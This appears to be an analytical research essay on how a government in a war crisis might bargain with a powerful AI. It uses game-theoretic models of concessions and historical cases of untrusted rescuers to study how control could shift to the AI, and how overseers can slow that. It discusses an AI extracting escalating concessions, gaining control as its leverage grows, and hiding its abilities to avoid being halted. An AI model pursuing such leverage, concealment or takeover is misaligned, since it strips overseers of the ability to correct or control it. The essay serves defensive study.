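That later check depends on records, and the war might destroy them. The government could send its logs abroad every day. Investigators might also need the AI itself, but the government should avoid handing over a copy in another country. If it stores one there, it could encrypt the copy and divide the key among several institutions so that none of them could run it alone.

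Delayed payment doesn't suit an AI that cares little about the distant future. An immediate donation to a cause would work for some of these AIs and take only hours. Computing time for the AI's own projects would be less practical, because the army would need the same chips.

The AI also has to believe the offer. Transformer reports that developers often test AI systems in invented high-stakes situations. A message saying that the country will fall in three weeks, and that the AI can ask for whatever it wants in return for its help, would look a lot like one of these tests. Finnveden, Taylor and Dalton have proposed that developers mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag that they never use in tests. The AI would have little reason to trust the tag unless developers had used it truthfully for some time before the crisis.

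A little evidence suggests that people will keep such promises. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they did donate the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare, so the experiment is weaker evidence that money will buy an AI's help.

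Lloyd's Open Form is probably the best model for a crisis that lasts days. Lennox-King notes that ships sometimes suffered fatal delays while their captains asked the owners for instructions. Many ships now carry the form, and a captain can sign it at once because it doesn't settle the price. A government could prepare a similar agreement with an AI in peacetime. The AI would help immediately, and arbitrators in another country would decide later what it had earned, but they would have no power to award it control.

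Such an agreement could replace control as a guarantee for an AI that mainly feared being cheated, as long as the government deposited the money before the war. Otherwise the arbitrators would have to collect it from a government that no longer needed the AI. The agreement wouldn't satisfy an AI that wanted control for its own sake or expected to get more by force.

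## How fast repeated concessions move control to the AI

The sixth premise is that giving the AI control strengthens its next demand. Whether the AI gains full control depends mostly on how much each concession improves its chances in an open conflict with the government, and on how much such a conflict would harm the government while the enemy is still advancing.

### When the prize is also the weapon

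The standard model of this problem comes from *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), in which two states divide territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War is costly for both and leaves one of them with all the territory. Each state's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land bargains from a weaker position in the next round.

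In Fearon's model, a state never chooses to fight rather than start making concessions, provided that the two sides can divide the land as finely as they like and that a little more land never causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. The state making demands can then always find a slice so small that its opponent would rather give it up than fight over it. Political scientists call this "salami tactics".

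In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The state that gives way then loses a slice of

c(1 − δ)²

in each round, where c is what a war would cost it and δ is its patience, as in Rubinstein's model. Suppose a war would cost as much as the whole territory is worth in one round. If δ is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory, and a state that starts with 80% lasts 80 rounds. If δ is 0.5, each slice is 25%, and the same state is gone in four.

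A patient state gives up less at a time because it cares more about being weaker later. If land had no effect on military strength, a state with a δ of 0.9 would give up 10% at once and nothing after that. An advancing enemy makes a government impatient. In Rubinstein's model, impatience gives the AI a larger share, and here it also makes that share grow faster.

The final outcome depends on how much territory affects the odds of winning a war. If small transfers change the odds a lot, the side that starts weaker loses everything or nearly everything. If they change the odds only a little, concessions lead to a stable division from almost any starting point. Suppose that war costs the same as before, that δ is 0.9, and that each extra percentage point of land adds half a point to the chance of winning. The state making demands then ends up with 70% of the land and stops there. If each point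 of land instead adds two points to the chance of winning, there is no such stopping point. The state making demands takes everything if it starts with more than 40%. If it starts with less, it must keep making concessions to avoid a war and ends up with very little.

The right to make the only offer was worth almost 40 points in a single bargain with the AI, but in Fearon's repeated version it does little to help a state that starts out too weak. Fearon shows that much the same pattern holds under other bargaining procedures, as long as either side can fight in any round and the shares keep moving in one direction.

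Control over an AI is probably closer to the sensitive case. An AI with a good deal of authority would still lose a confrontation while the off switch works and loyal guards hold the data centre. It would probably win once it has copies elsewhere and commands most of the drones. Somewhere between those two situations, a fairly small concession must make a large difference.

### A government that gives way at each renewal

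An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the AI has a share a of control, and its terms come up for renewal from time to time. If the two sides can't agree, there is an open break, in which the government tries to switch the AI off and the AI resists. The AI wins with probability

p(a) = aᵐ / (aᵐ + (1 − a)ᵐ)

Fearon suggests this curve, but the rest of the example is not from the paper. The number m sets how sensitive the AI's odds of winning are to its share of control. When m is 2, an AI with 20% of control has a 6% chance of winning, and an AI with 80% has a 94% chance. When m is 0.5, those chances are 33% and 67%.

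An open break costs the government c, measured as a fraction of full control, whoever wins. The cost is high while the enemy is close, because the front may collapse while the government and the AI fight each other. On average the government can expect 1 − p(a) − c from a break. If it looks no further than the next renewal, it will let the AI's share rise to p(a) + c rather than risk one. So at each renewal,

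new share = the larger of a and p(a) + c, up to 1

| Cost of a break (c) | Sensitivity of the odds | AI's share after each renewal, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | High (m = 2) | 36%, 54%, 88%, 100% |
| 0.3 | Low (m = 0.5) | 63%, 87%, 100% |
| 0.1 | High (m = 2) | Stays at 20% |
| 0.1 | Low (m = 0.5) | 43%, 57%, 63%, 67%, 69%, 70%, settling near 71% |

When a break causes a loss of 0.3, the AI gets everything within four renewals, whether or not the odds are sensitive. For both values of m, the threshold is a loss of about 0.15, above which the AI eventually gets everything from any starting share.

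When the loss from a break is only 0.1, sensitivity matters as it does in Fearon's model. With low sensitivity, the AI's share settles at about 71%. With high sensitivity, an AI that starts with 20% gains nothing, but one that starts with more than about 39% eventually takes everything. For example, a starting share of 45% rises to 50%, 60%, 80% and then 100%.

The rule favours the AI in two ways. First, it assumes that the AI never gives back any control. But if the AI has 20% of control, sensitivity is high and the government would lose little from a break, the government would do better to force one. If the AI had to make concessions to prevent that, its share would fall to about 12%. Second, the rule lets the AI make a final offer at every renewal and ignores what the AI would lose in a break. If the government would lose c and the AI cA, and they split the gains from avoiding a break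 evenly, the AI's new share is p(a) + (c − cA)/2. With losses of 0.3 for the government and 0.1 for the AI, this adds 0.1 to p(a), so the AI does no better than in the bottom two rows of the table. An AI that also has something to lose from a break therefore takes control much more slowly, and may never get all of it.

The government's loss from a break, c, could also be far above 0.3. If the country would certainly fall during a break, c is close to 1 and a short-sighted government hands over everything at the first renewal. The speed of concessions is only in question if the government could survive without the AI's cooperation, at least for a while.

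### What happens when the danger passes

Suppose the enemy withdraws and the loss from a break drops from 0.3 to 0.1. When the odds are highly sensitive, the AI's share of control stays at 36% if the government has made only one concession. If the government has made two, the AI has 54%, and its share keeps rising in peacetime to 68%, 91% and then 100%.

With low sensitivity, the second concession does less damage. After one concession, the AI's share drifts from 63% to about 71%. After two, the AI has 87% and the government has 13%. But the government now expects 18% from a break, so it can credibly threaten one and may get something back.

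In this example, continuing danger causes the shift, and what the government concedes during the danger determines whether the shift stops when the danger ends. The government doesn't know m, so it can't tell which concession will take the AI past the point of no return.

Past experience could also mislead officials. If the loss from a break is 0.16 and the odds are highly sensitive, the AI's share rises from 20% to 33% over the first ten renewals, or about 1.3 points per renewal. Officials who expected this pace to continue would think they had another fifty renewals before the AI took everything, when they would have only six.

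### A government that looks ahead

A less short-sighted government would also consider how each concession weakens its position in later rounds. It might then prefer to break with the AI now, while it can still win, rather than accept a bargain that leaves it too weak to resist later.

This is another commitment problem, because a side that is growing stronger will have little reason to keep today's promises. Fearon used this to explain wars in a 1995 paper, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives a version with two periods. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning a fight now and p₂ its chance in the next period. The declining side has patience δ and would pay c for a fight. It prefers to fight now, even if the other side offers it everything for the present, when

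p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c] / δ

Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning a break today and a break would lower the government's payoff by 0.3. A patient government (δ = 0.9) should force a break if it expects the AI's chance to exceed 46% in the next period. If δ is 0.5, it should wait unless it expects that chance to exceed 90%, and if δ is 0.3, it should never force a break, however strong the AI will become. A government with an enemy army three weeks from its capital may not care much about next year's balance of power, so it may keep making concessions when a more patient government would force a break.

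Mohseni applies the same logic to people and AI in general. In the paper's fifth proposition, people who have an agreement with an AI can stop developing more capable and independent AI, which preserves the current terms. If they don't stop, the two sides bargain again later, when the AI is stronger. People stop when the later agreement would leave them with less than they have now.

Suppose the current agreement gives people 60 and the AI 40. Continuing would raise the total to 150, but it would also strengthen the AI, which would then leave people with only 50. People would therefore halt, and the two sides would lose the extra 50. If the AI could bind itself now to leave people 70, both would gain from continuing. Mohseni proves that when an AI can commit itself in this way, people never halt when halting would leave both sides worse off.

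A sufficiently aligned AI wouldn't need to commit, because people could expect it to treat them well anyway. But partial alignment can be worse than none. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, people halt, at a loss to both sides, in most of the later situations if the AI doesn't care about them at all, and in even more if it cares moderately. A moderately aligned AI gives people better terms now, so they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only when the AI is close to perfectly aligned.

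A government at war is in a worse position than the people in this model, because halting doesn't preserve its current terms. If it refuses the AI more chips or more freedom, the enemy keeps advancing. The government also has to know when to halt, and Mohseni shows that even an aligned AI has reason to hide its abilities if it expects people to halt it for being too capable.

Looking ahead matters most when a concession would suddenly shift the odds. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river. Each is fairly safe while it holds its own bank, but a state that loses its bank can no longer defend itself. A state that cares enough about the future will fight rather than give up even a little ground there, though it would concede the same amount of open country. Copies of the AI outside the government's reach are probably the clearest equivalent of the river bank. A government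 might therefore grant dozens of small requests and then risk ruin to refuse one that looks no bigger.

### Trading away the sources of power

If the declining side fears that the other will become too strong, the two can address this commitment problem by bargaining over how strong each will be. Chadefaux shows that war never happens in the two-period model if the sides can divide their military resources as well as the prize. The rising side gives up enough of those resources now to make its promise to behave later credible. This works however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

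States have made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. In the Washington treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their navies, and carrying it out meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The authority could give early warning if either country tried to rearm, though it couldn't physically stop them.

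Similarly, the AI might take command of the drones and, in exchange, agree to run only on chips that stop working unless officers enter a new code every morning. It would have more authority over the war but no better chance of winning a conflict with the government. Or it could accept a reward that doesn't make it stronger, such as a donation to charity.

Chadefaux also explains when such bargains fail, and several of the reasons apply here. One is that the prize may itself be the source of strength. An AI that wants chips for its own projects also becomes stronger by having them. Fearon's weaker state still never fights in this situation, but Chadefaux finds that this result requires both sides to be equally patient. If the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side, war can break out because the rising side won't give up enough today to make up for its greater strength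 tomorrow.

In the war example, the AI is usually more patient than the government. That makes an open break less likely, although the AI may gain control peacefully instead. The danger of a break could rise after the war, when the government starts to think about the next decade and the AI expects its developers to replace it within months.

Some kinds of strength are also hard to give back. Chadefaux mentions knowledge and experience. For example, an AI that has learned how the army's communications work can't credibly return that knowledge. But knowledge without equipment is rarely enough to win a war, so the government could still limit the AI's strength by controlling its chips and its access to weapons. Strength that is gained all at once is a bigger problem, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, which is Chadefaux's example, or control of an off switch.

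Third parties are the most serious obstacle. A country that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against its others. In Chadefaux's three-country model, this weakness can be serious enough that the country chooses war instead. The principal always faces a third party, the enemy. An AI that agreed to run on half its chips would reassure the cabinet but also help the army it is supposed to stop. The cabinet and the AI should therefore look for limits that would matter in a fight between them but make little difference at the front. The morning code is such a limit, as long as the officers who enter it survive.

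Whoever signs the bargain may also have trouble keeping it. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason, and a would-be assassin later attacked him. New leaders may drop their predecessors' promises too. A retrained version of the AI might have different goals that give it no reason to honour the agreement.

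### What accepting harsh terms reveals

We have assumed so far that both sides know how badly the government needs the AI. If the AI doesn't know, it can learn something each time the government gives way. For example, if the cabinet agrees to end monitoring, the AI can infer that the government probably has no ally coming to help.

*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023), a preliminary paper, studies a relationship in which one side makes a demand in every round. The other side either accepts or leaves for good, and only it knows how good its alternative is. Those with good alternatives leave early, so anyone who stays after a harsh demand probably has a bad alternative, which seems to invite a harsher demand.

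The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that concessions need not lead to larger demands. In his model, the side making demands does best to choose one demand and repeat it forever. A larger demand would gain more from those who accepted it but lose those who would leave, and the original demand already balances these effects. Early departures don't change that balance, so the demanding side has no reason to ask for more later.

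Gieczewski finds that very small disturbances can overturn this result. Suppose a demand is sometimes slightly harder to accept than usual, and the side making it can't see when. In the war example, the disturbance might be a lost battle or a quarrel in the cabinet. If the AI asks for a little more than it knows is safe, it loses the government only when the government is already near its limit and an unusually bad disturbance hits in the same round. If each has a 1% chance, they coincide about once in 10,000 rounds, so the AI collects the extra gain almost every time.

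The AI therefore keeps raising its demands. If the government cares only about the current round, they rise until it leaves, which is certain to happen eventually. Long periods of small increases can alternate with sudden jumps that bring a high risk that the government will leave.

In Fearon's model, the side that concedes grows weaker and keeps conceding, whereas in Gieczewski's it doesn't grow weaker and eventually walks out. A government that walks out during a war may be conquered, so the AI could lose its payment for the rescue by taking a series of small risks that each looked worthwhile.

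A government that looks ahead can discourage this, because it may leave early if it expects much worse terms later. Gieczewski shows that when the AI can commit to a schedule of demands and the government is at least as patient as the AI, the AI stops before the point at which the government would certainly leave. When the government is less patient than the AI, the schedule still ends with the government leaving. An advancing enemy again removes a protection the government would have in peacetime.

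It also helps the government to see exactly what the AI is asking for. If it notices a slightly higher demand, it may take this as a warning of much higher ones and leave, which gives the AI a reason to be careful. This deterrent is much weaker if the government sees only the total burden and can't separate the demand from ordinary difficulties. The officers in the war example are in this position, because the AI's plans mix real technical requirements with its own demands. Gieczewski's result assumes either a naive government or disturbances that are rarely near their worst, so it doesn't cover every case.

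An AI that runs the government's intelligence service might know from the beginning how desperate the government is. It would then learn nothing from small concessions, so it could make its full demand immediately.

### From renewals to days

Four renewals could take four days or four years. In the war example, the AI might submit a new plan every morning with a new list of restrictions to lift. The costly path in the table would then end in the first week, long before the enemy reached the capital. A company that renews its contract with an AI supplier once a year would take four years to complete the same path.

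Frequent demands alone aren't enough to move control quickly, though. Fearon points out that a round must be long enough for a state both to answer an offer and to turn new territory into military strength. Similarly, in the example with renewals, an AI that asks again before its last concession has improved its odds gets nothing, because it already has everything the government would give up to avoid a break. The pace therefore depends on whichever takes longer, reopening the terms or putting the last concession to use.

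Some concessions take effect much sooner than others. An AI could probably use extra chips within hours, and freedom from approvals within a day or two. Influence over a successor would do little until the successor had been trained and deployed, which might take months. Concessions the government can easily reverse also matter less, because the AI may lose its advantage at the next renewal.

Dependence usually develops more slowly, and it works by increasing the loss from a break. Suppose the AI does all the planning, so the army sends its planners to fight. For the first few weeks they could return to their old jobs. After a year some are dead, the maps are out of date and the new officers have never planned a battle. If the loss from a break was 0.1 at the start and is 0.16 now, an AI with 20% of control could gain no more at the start but will now slowly gain all of it, even though neither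 its abilities nor the enemy's position has changed.

Control can also move quickly to an AI when there is no enemy and the AI demands nothing. A software company might let an AI write most of its code because this is cheaper. Its programmers would then leave or get out of practice, and after two years the company couldn't fix its own product without the AI. The speed of such delegation shows how soon an AI would have leverage if it wanted to use it.

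### Ways to slow the shift

The government could hand over control in stages, giving the AI 5 points each time it holds the front for another two days, rather than all 55 in advance. If the AI stops cooperating, the government has given up at most 5 points for nothing. The AI takes a similarly small risk, so neither side has to trust the other very much.

A staged exchange of control looks just like salami tactics, because each concession is too small to justify a break but makes the AI stronger. In the example with highly sensitive odds, an AI that starts with 20% and gets 5 points at a time passes 39% at the fourth concession. After that it no longer needs the schedule, even in peacetime. Stages are much safer if the government offers something that doesn't help the AI win a break, such as deposits with the trustees of a foundation.

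The original commitment problem returns in the last stage, because whichever side delivers first has to trust the other. Cheating is less tempting if that stage is small, or if the two sides expect to deal with each other after the war. A rescue with an obvious end, such as the enemy's surrender, gives them less reason to expect further dealings than a long series of ordinary trades does.

Expiry dates would make every concession lapse unless the government renewed it, which removes the assumption that the AI always keeps what it has. Suppose the government made one concession during the war, so the AI's share is 36%, and the loss from a break is now 0.1. If the odds are highly sensitive, the AI's share falls to 34%, 31% and 26% at the next three renewals and eventually to about 12%. If the government made two concessions and the AI's share is 54%, the expiry date doesn't help, because the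 AI would probably win a break over it.

Expiry dates can also backfire in an emergency. Each one reopens the terms, giving the AI another chance to ask for more while losing its help would be dangerous. A concession that expires every week could therefore move control faster than one with no expiry date. It may be better for concessions to last until the fighting stops and then end together, on a signal that neither the AI nor a nervous cabinet can postpone. An armistice that a foreign ally has to confirm might serve as that signal.

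In the example, the government's most useful protection is the ability to manage without the AI, because this directly reduces the loss from a break. If the government had kept enough planners, radios and ordinary drones to reduce that loss from 0.3 to 0.14, an AI with 20% of control and highly sensitive odds would have gained nothing, even during the war. With low sensitivity, the AI's share of control would have stopped at about 82% instead of reaching 100%.

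Maintaining this capacity during a war takes planners and chips that a desperate cabinet will want on the main job. Officers who plan one part of the front by hand will probably do it worse than the AI, and people may die as a result. If the capacity didn't exist before the crisis, three weeks isn't long enough to build much of it. Mohseni similarly advises building devices that commit an AI to future terms while people can still halt the AI's development. The terms of a later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might by then be able to outthink whoever enforced them.

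A fallback also needs regular practice. If officers run the whole front without the AI for one day a month, the government learns roughly how much it would lose by breaking with the AI. Without such tests, the government would have to guess or ask the AI.

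## What rescuers of states and firms have demanded

Governments and companies facing ruin have often turned to rescuers they couldn't fully trust. Their experience is a rough test of whether desperate parties lose control, and how quickly. The useful facts about each case are how bad the alternative was, what the rescuer asked for and got, how long control took to pass to the rescuer, and whether the rescued party ever regained it.

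### Tlaxcala and Cortés

In 1519 Tlaxcala was an independent state in central Mexico, surrounded by the empire of the Mexica, the people now usually called Aztecs. According to Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, the Mexica had recently besieged it for months, cut off its salt and forced it to pay tribute. (Ocon takes the details of the siege from a single modern history with methods Ocon considers questionable.)

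When Hernán Cortés arrived that August with a few hundred Spaniards and offered an alliance, Tlaxcala's council decided to accept in public but attack him anyway. The council could blame somebody else if the attack failed. It did fail, and in September the Tlaxcalans asked for peace. In the letter from Cortés that Fitch (2004) reproduces, their general asks him to admit them to the king of Spain's service and pardon their past errors. Cortés got their allegiance, food, lodging and an army of 10,000 to 12,000 men.

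Tlaxcala already had one enemy when Cortés arrived and became its second. He offered to stop fighting the Tlaxcalans if they obeyed him, so he was part of the danger he offered to rescue them from.

Ten months later, Cortés himself needed rescuing. The Mexica drove him and his allies out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and the survivors reached Tlaxcala about a week later, wounded and hungry. Cossich Vielman and Jaramillo Arango (2020), in *El regreso del ejército aliado a Tlaxcala relatado por sus protagonistas*, point out that Cortés, who usually presents himself as master of every situation, admits in his report to the emperor that he wasn't sure of a friendly welcome. He also complains that the first friendly town would accept only gold for its food, and that his men were too needy to refuse. Three days later he gave some of his remaining jewels to two of Tlaxcala's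 rulers.

According to Ocon, the Tlaxcalans also had a competing offer from the Mexica, who secretly promised them a quarter of their territory to destroy the Spaniards. Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had led the attack the year before, wanted to accept, but the council refused after a heated debate. Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, gives two reasons for the refusal. Abandoning an ally after a defeat would have been treachery by local standards, and nothing guaranteed that the Mexica would keep the peace they were proposing (a commitment problem).

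The Tlaxcalans seem to have asked Cortés for a great deal. In 1565 Tlaxcala's council had 17 Spanish veterans questioned about the war. Guzmán Ortiz (2021), in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala*, quotes the question about what Cortés had promised while he was recovering in Tlaxcala. The promises it lists include the city of Cholula, a share of everything he conquered, command of the fortress to be built in Mexico City, and freedom from tribute forever.

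Cortés's promise to Tlaxcala, if he really made it, would be good evidence that a desperate principal promises nearly anything. But the first petition to mention it dates from 1562, more than forty years later, and came from people who wanted a tax exemption. Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, warns that Tlaxcala distorted its history to win privileges, and that its petitions seem to have left out the battles of 1519. However, a royal order of 1575 treated the promise as genuine.

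### What became of the promise

The Spanish crown started collecting tribute from Tlaxcala soon after the war. From 1522 the province had to deliver 8,000 fanegas (an old Spanish measure of grain) of maize a year, regardless of what the harvest was worth. Between 1527 and 1585 Tlaxcala's council organised six voyages to Spain to ask for new privileges and defend the ones it had.

Guzmán Ortiz describes how little the Tlaxcalans gained from their biggest success, the king's 1585 decision to exempt them from all tribute. The tribute had been renamed "acknowledgement" ten years earlier, and treasury officials kept collecting it. In 1590 the crown promised not to raise the payment for thirty years, but three years later the viceroy imposed a new levy. The council agreed to pay it for two years, and officials kept demanding it after that. Neither time limit held, because nobody could make the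 crown observe it. The levy was fixed at 8,000 pesos a year for 16,000 households. The council later complained that epidemics had left fewer than 7,000, so each household owed more than twice as much. Between 1597 and 1608, as the province's debts mounted, the authorities jailed 27 nobles.

In 1520 the Tlaxcalans rescued Cortés, so their position resembles that of the AI in the war example. They kept the gold he gave them on the spot but got little of what he was supposed to give them after the victory. An AI that knew this history would have some reason to insist on payment in advance.

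The Tlaxcalans' bargaining position also got much worse because their rescue of the Spanish succeeded. In July 1520 they could have joined the Mexica, the only rival to the Spanish for their support. After Tenochtitlan fell with their help in August 1521, as Ocon observes, no other power was left to contest Spanish rule, and they had to pursue their interests within it.

The Tlaxcalans lost control slowly, however. In Gibson's account, they and the Spaniards were enemies in 1519. Around 1550 the Tlaxcalan council was vigorous, ran the province through its own nobles and agreed with the Spaniards about most things. By 1600 its officials were in jail, and for many months the council did not govern. Early in the seventeenth century the governors were of mixed descent and often came from outside Tlaxcala.

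Bargaining explains only part of this. Gibson attributes the later decline largely to the growth in Spanish and mixed-race settlers as the native population fell. Some autonomy also survived in places that had rescued nobody. Lockhart notes in *Complex Municipalities* that native states all over central Mexico lasted in recognisable form through the sixteenth century, and many far longer.

The crown gave many provinces to Spanish settlers as sources of labour and tribute, but it spared Tlaxcala in return for its help. Ocon compares Tlaxcala with the Purhépecha, a people further west who surrendered without a fight and were also granted autonomy. A Spanish commander conquered them anyway in 1530, on the grounds that they weren't handing over enough gold.

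Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses this case and others to argue that small forces with a modest advantage in technology and cunning have conquered whole regions by recruiting local allies, and that an AI might do the same. In one version, humans who follow AI advisers defeat those who don't, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Kokotajlo adds that the Spanish later betrayed their allies in violation of signed treaties. For Tlaxcala, "signed" is probably an overstatement, since the evidence is of a spoken promise that one side wrote down decades later. Kokotajlo, who admits to not being a historian, has better support for the claim about alliances, since Cortés couldn't have taken Tenochtitlan without them.

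### Byzantium and the Catalan Company

Some rescuers have taken much more and taken it sooner. In 1303 the Byzantine emperor Andronikos II was losing Asia Minor to Turkish principalities and hired about 6,500 Catalan mercenaries who had lost their work when peace came to Sicily. Their leader, Roger de Flor, received command of the imperial fleet and a marriage into the emperor's family. The Catalans drove the Turks back in several places, but they also cost a great deal, plundered the people they were supposed to protect, and became harder to control.

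In April 1305 Roger was murdered while visiting the emperor's son and co-ruler, Michael IX. If the Byzantines meant this to shut the Catalans down, it failed. The Catalans chose new leaders, and in July about 2,500 of them defeated an imperial army of about 6,000. They spent the next two years or so ravaging Thrace, the region closest to the capital. Then they moved on to Greece and worked for the duke of Athens, who tried to dismiss most of them without full pay. In 1311 they killed him in battle and took his duchy, which Catalans held for more than seventy years.

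The Byzantines hired the Catalan Company to save Asia Minor, and within two years they had lost control of Thrace as well. They recovered Thrace only because the company left, and they never recovered most of Asia Minor.

This resembles the argument from ruin, except that the damage came each time after an employer tried to get rid of the Catalans or avoid paying them, not from the Catalans raising their price at each renewal. In the earlier model's terms, the Byzantines forced an open break when their chance of winning it was much lower than they thought. They also misjudged what held the company together. A government that shut down one copy of an AI while others were running could make the same mistake.

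### Security in return for mines

Modern mercenaries have usually asked for money and minerals. By early 1995, rebels in Sierra Leone had come close to the capital, Freetown, and the military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company staffed largely by former soldiers. The company pushed the rebels back from Freetown within weeks and retook the main diamond district within months.

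Sierra Leone's contract with Executive Outcomes came to roughly $35 million over 21 months, and the government fell far behind with the payments. Branch Energy, a mining company closely linked to Executive Outcomes, obtained diamond concessions. But the government still decided whether the company's soldiers stayed. The rebels wanted them gone, and a peace agreement signed in November 1996 required them to leave, which they did early in 1997. That May, army officers overthrew the elected president and invited the rebels to share power. The war lasted until 2002 and ended only after the United Nations and Britain sent troops.

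Sierra Leone gave up money and some mining rights but very little control, yet it had no way to survive without its rescuer. Similarly, a government can keep its right to dismiss an AI and still be ruined if it exercises that right.

In 2018, when the government of the Central African Republic held little territory outside the capital, Russian instructors arrived, many of them from the Wagner Group, a private army with ties to the Russian state. A Russian became the president's security adviser, and companies linked to Wagner obtained gold and diamond licences. When rebels advanced on the capital around the election of December 2020, Wagner's fighters and Rwandan troops drove them off. The government kept Wagner on, and the group's role spread to customs and timber.

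Here the rescuer did gain influence in stages, over about three years, while the danger continued. It is unclear how much of this the president regarded as a loss, since Wagner's men protected him personally and a 2023 referendum removed the limit on his terms in office. The bargain may have been good for him but bad for the country. Wagner's founder died in a plane crash in 2023, two months after leading a mutiny in Russia, but the fighters stayed. In 2025 Moscow was pressing the government to replace them with a force under the Russian defence ministry. That would shift the influence from one group of Russians to another without returning any of it to the government.

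### Britain in 1940 and 1941

Britain is a case against the argument. After France fell in June 1940, Britain faced Germany with no other great power on its side, and by the end of the year it was running out of dollars to pay for American weapons. The alternative to American help was possible invasion, or a negotiated peace that would have left Germany in control of the continent. In May, ministers had discussed asking about peace terms through Italy and decided against it.

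The United States drove a hard bargain with Britain during the Second World War. In September 1940 it gave Britain 50 old destroyers in exchange for 99-year leases to build bases on British territory from Newfoundland to British Guiana. It also wanted an assurance that the British fleet would never surrender to Germany. Before Congress approved large-scale aid in March 1941, an American warship collected British gold from South Africa, and Britain had to sell American Viscose, a valuable company in the United States, at a poor price. In 1942 Britain agreed to work towards ending trade discrimination. The Americans understood this to include ending the preferences that held the British Empire together as a trading bloc.

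All this transferred wealth and influence within about two years, but not control of the government. Britain kept its own army, parliament and foreign policy, and the Americans closed most of the bases decades before the leases ran out. Britain later depended on American money, and during the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States withheld financial help until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. That was a serious loss of freedom, but it concerned one decision, and Britain kept the power to make later ones.

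Britain had no other rescuer and faced a frightening alternative, so the United States could probably have demanded more. But the United States wanted Germany stopped and the British navy afloat, and a bankrupt or resentful Britain would have served neither purpose. The rescuer's own disagreement payoff was therefore low too, so Britain's desperation alone does not easily explain the outcome.

### Companies rescued from bankruptcy

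Control can change hands much faster in business. In September 2008 the American insurer AIG owed more collateral on its financial contracts than it could raise, and expected to file for bankruptcy within about a day. A group of banks had tried to arrange a private loan and given up. On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered to lend up to $85 billion at 8.5 percentage points above a standard rate for loans between banks. In return the government would get 79.9% of the company. The directors had a few hours to decide. They accepted, and the chief executive lost his job.

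This is close to a single final offer, and the shareholders did about as badly as the theory predicts. They kept a fifth of the company, but that doesn't show they had bargaining power, because the government had its own accounting reasons to keep its stake below 80%.

The aftermath fits the argument less well. Within two months the government began to soften the loan's terms, partly because they were harsh enough to endanger the company. In December 2012, four years after AIG had given up nearly everything, the government sold its last shares and the company was again privately owned. The government's overall gain was about $23 billion.

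Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers in taking the shares, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worth nothing in a bankruptcy. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that any such claim belonged to AIG itself. Courts have cut the price of rescue at sea when a captain had no real choice, but the first judge here treated the desperate alternative as the reason the shareholders had lost nothing.

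Companies that are already bankrupt can borrow to keep operating. Under American law, a judge can let a new lender be repaid ahead of most existing creditors if the company can't borrow on easier terms. These lenders often ask for control as well as interest and fees. They may require the company to follow an approved budget and sell itself by a fixed date, and they can cut off the money if it doesn't. Other creditors can object in court, though, and may offer a cheaper loan. The lender's control ends when the company repays the loan or leaves bankruptcy, although by then the company may have a new owner.

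### What separates total from partial loss

| Rescued party | Alternative | What the rescuer asked | What it got | How long control took to move | Regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, 1519 | Siege by the Mexica and war with Cortés | Allegiance, soldiers, food | All of these, then tribute | Decades | No |
| Cortés, 1520 | Probable destruction | Gold, and reportedly a share of his conquests and no tribute | Gold and some privileges | None moved | Never lost it |
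| Byzantium, 1303 | Loss of Asia Minor | Pay, titles, command | These, then plunder | About two years | Only Thrace |
| Britain, 1940 | Invasion or a German peace | Bases, gold, trade concessions | Most of these | Months to two years | Mostly |
| AIG, 2008 | Bankruptcy within days | 79.9% of the company | All of it | Hours to agree | Yes, by 2012 |
| Sierra Leone, 1995 | Fall of the capital | Fees and diamond interests | Part of the fees, and concessions | Little moved | Kept it, then fell to a coup |
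| Central African Republic, 2018 | Rebel victory | Mines and influence | Both | About three years | Not by 2025 |

The severity of the alternative explains these results poorly. AIG's shareholders and Cortés both faced near-total loss, but the shareholders gave up most of their company at once, while Cortés paid some gold and later ruled the people who had saved him.

Shared interests explain more, provided they outlast the emergency. The United States still wanted a working Britain after 1945. In Juárez's account, the Spaniards wanted gold, glory and converts, while the Tlaxcalans wanted revenge and freedom. These aims were compatible only until their common enemy, the Mexica, was beaten. A government should therefore worry about what an AI will want after the war, even if both plainly want to win it.

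Competition between rescuers helped the party in trouble less often than theory suggests, mainly because there was seldom more than one rescuer. Competing banks could have offered AIG better terms, but they had dropped out. The Central African government had Rwandan troops as well as Russian ones, which may have given it some freedom of action, though it still depended on Wagner. Britain kept its independence without a rival rescuer, so competition isn't essential if the rescuer has other reasons for restraint.

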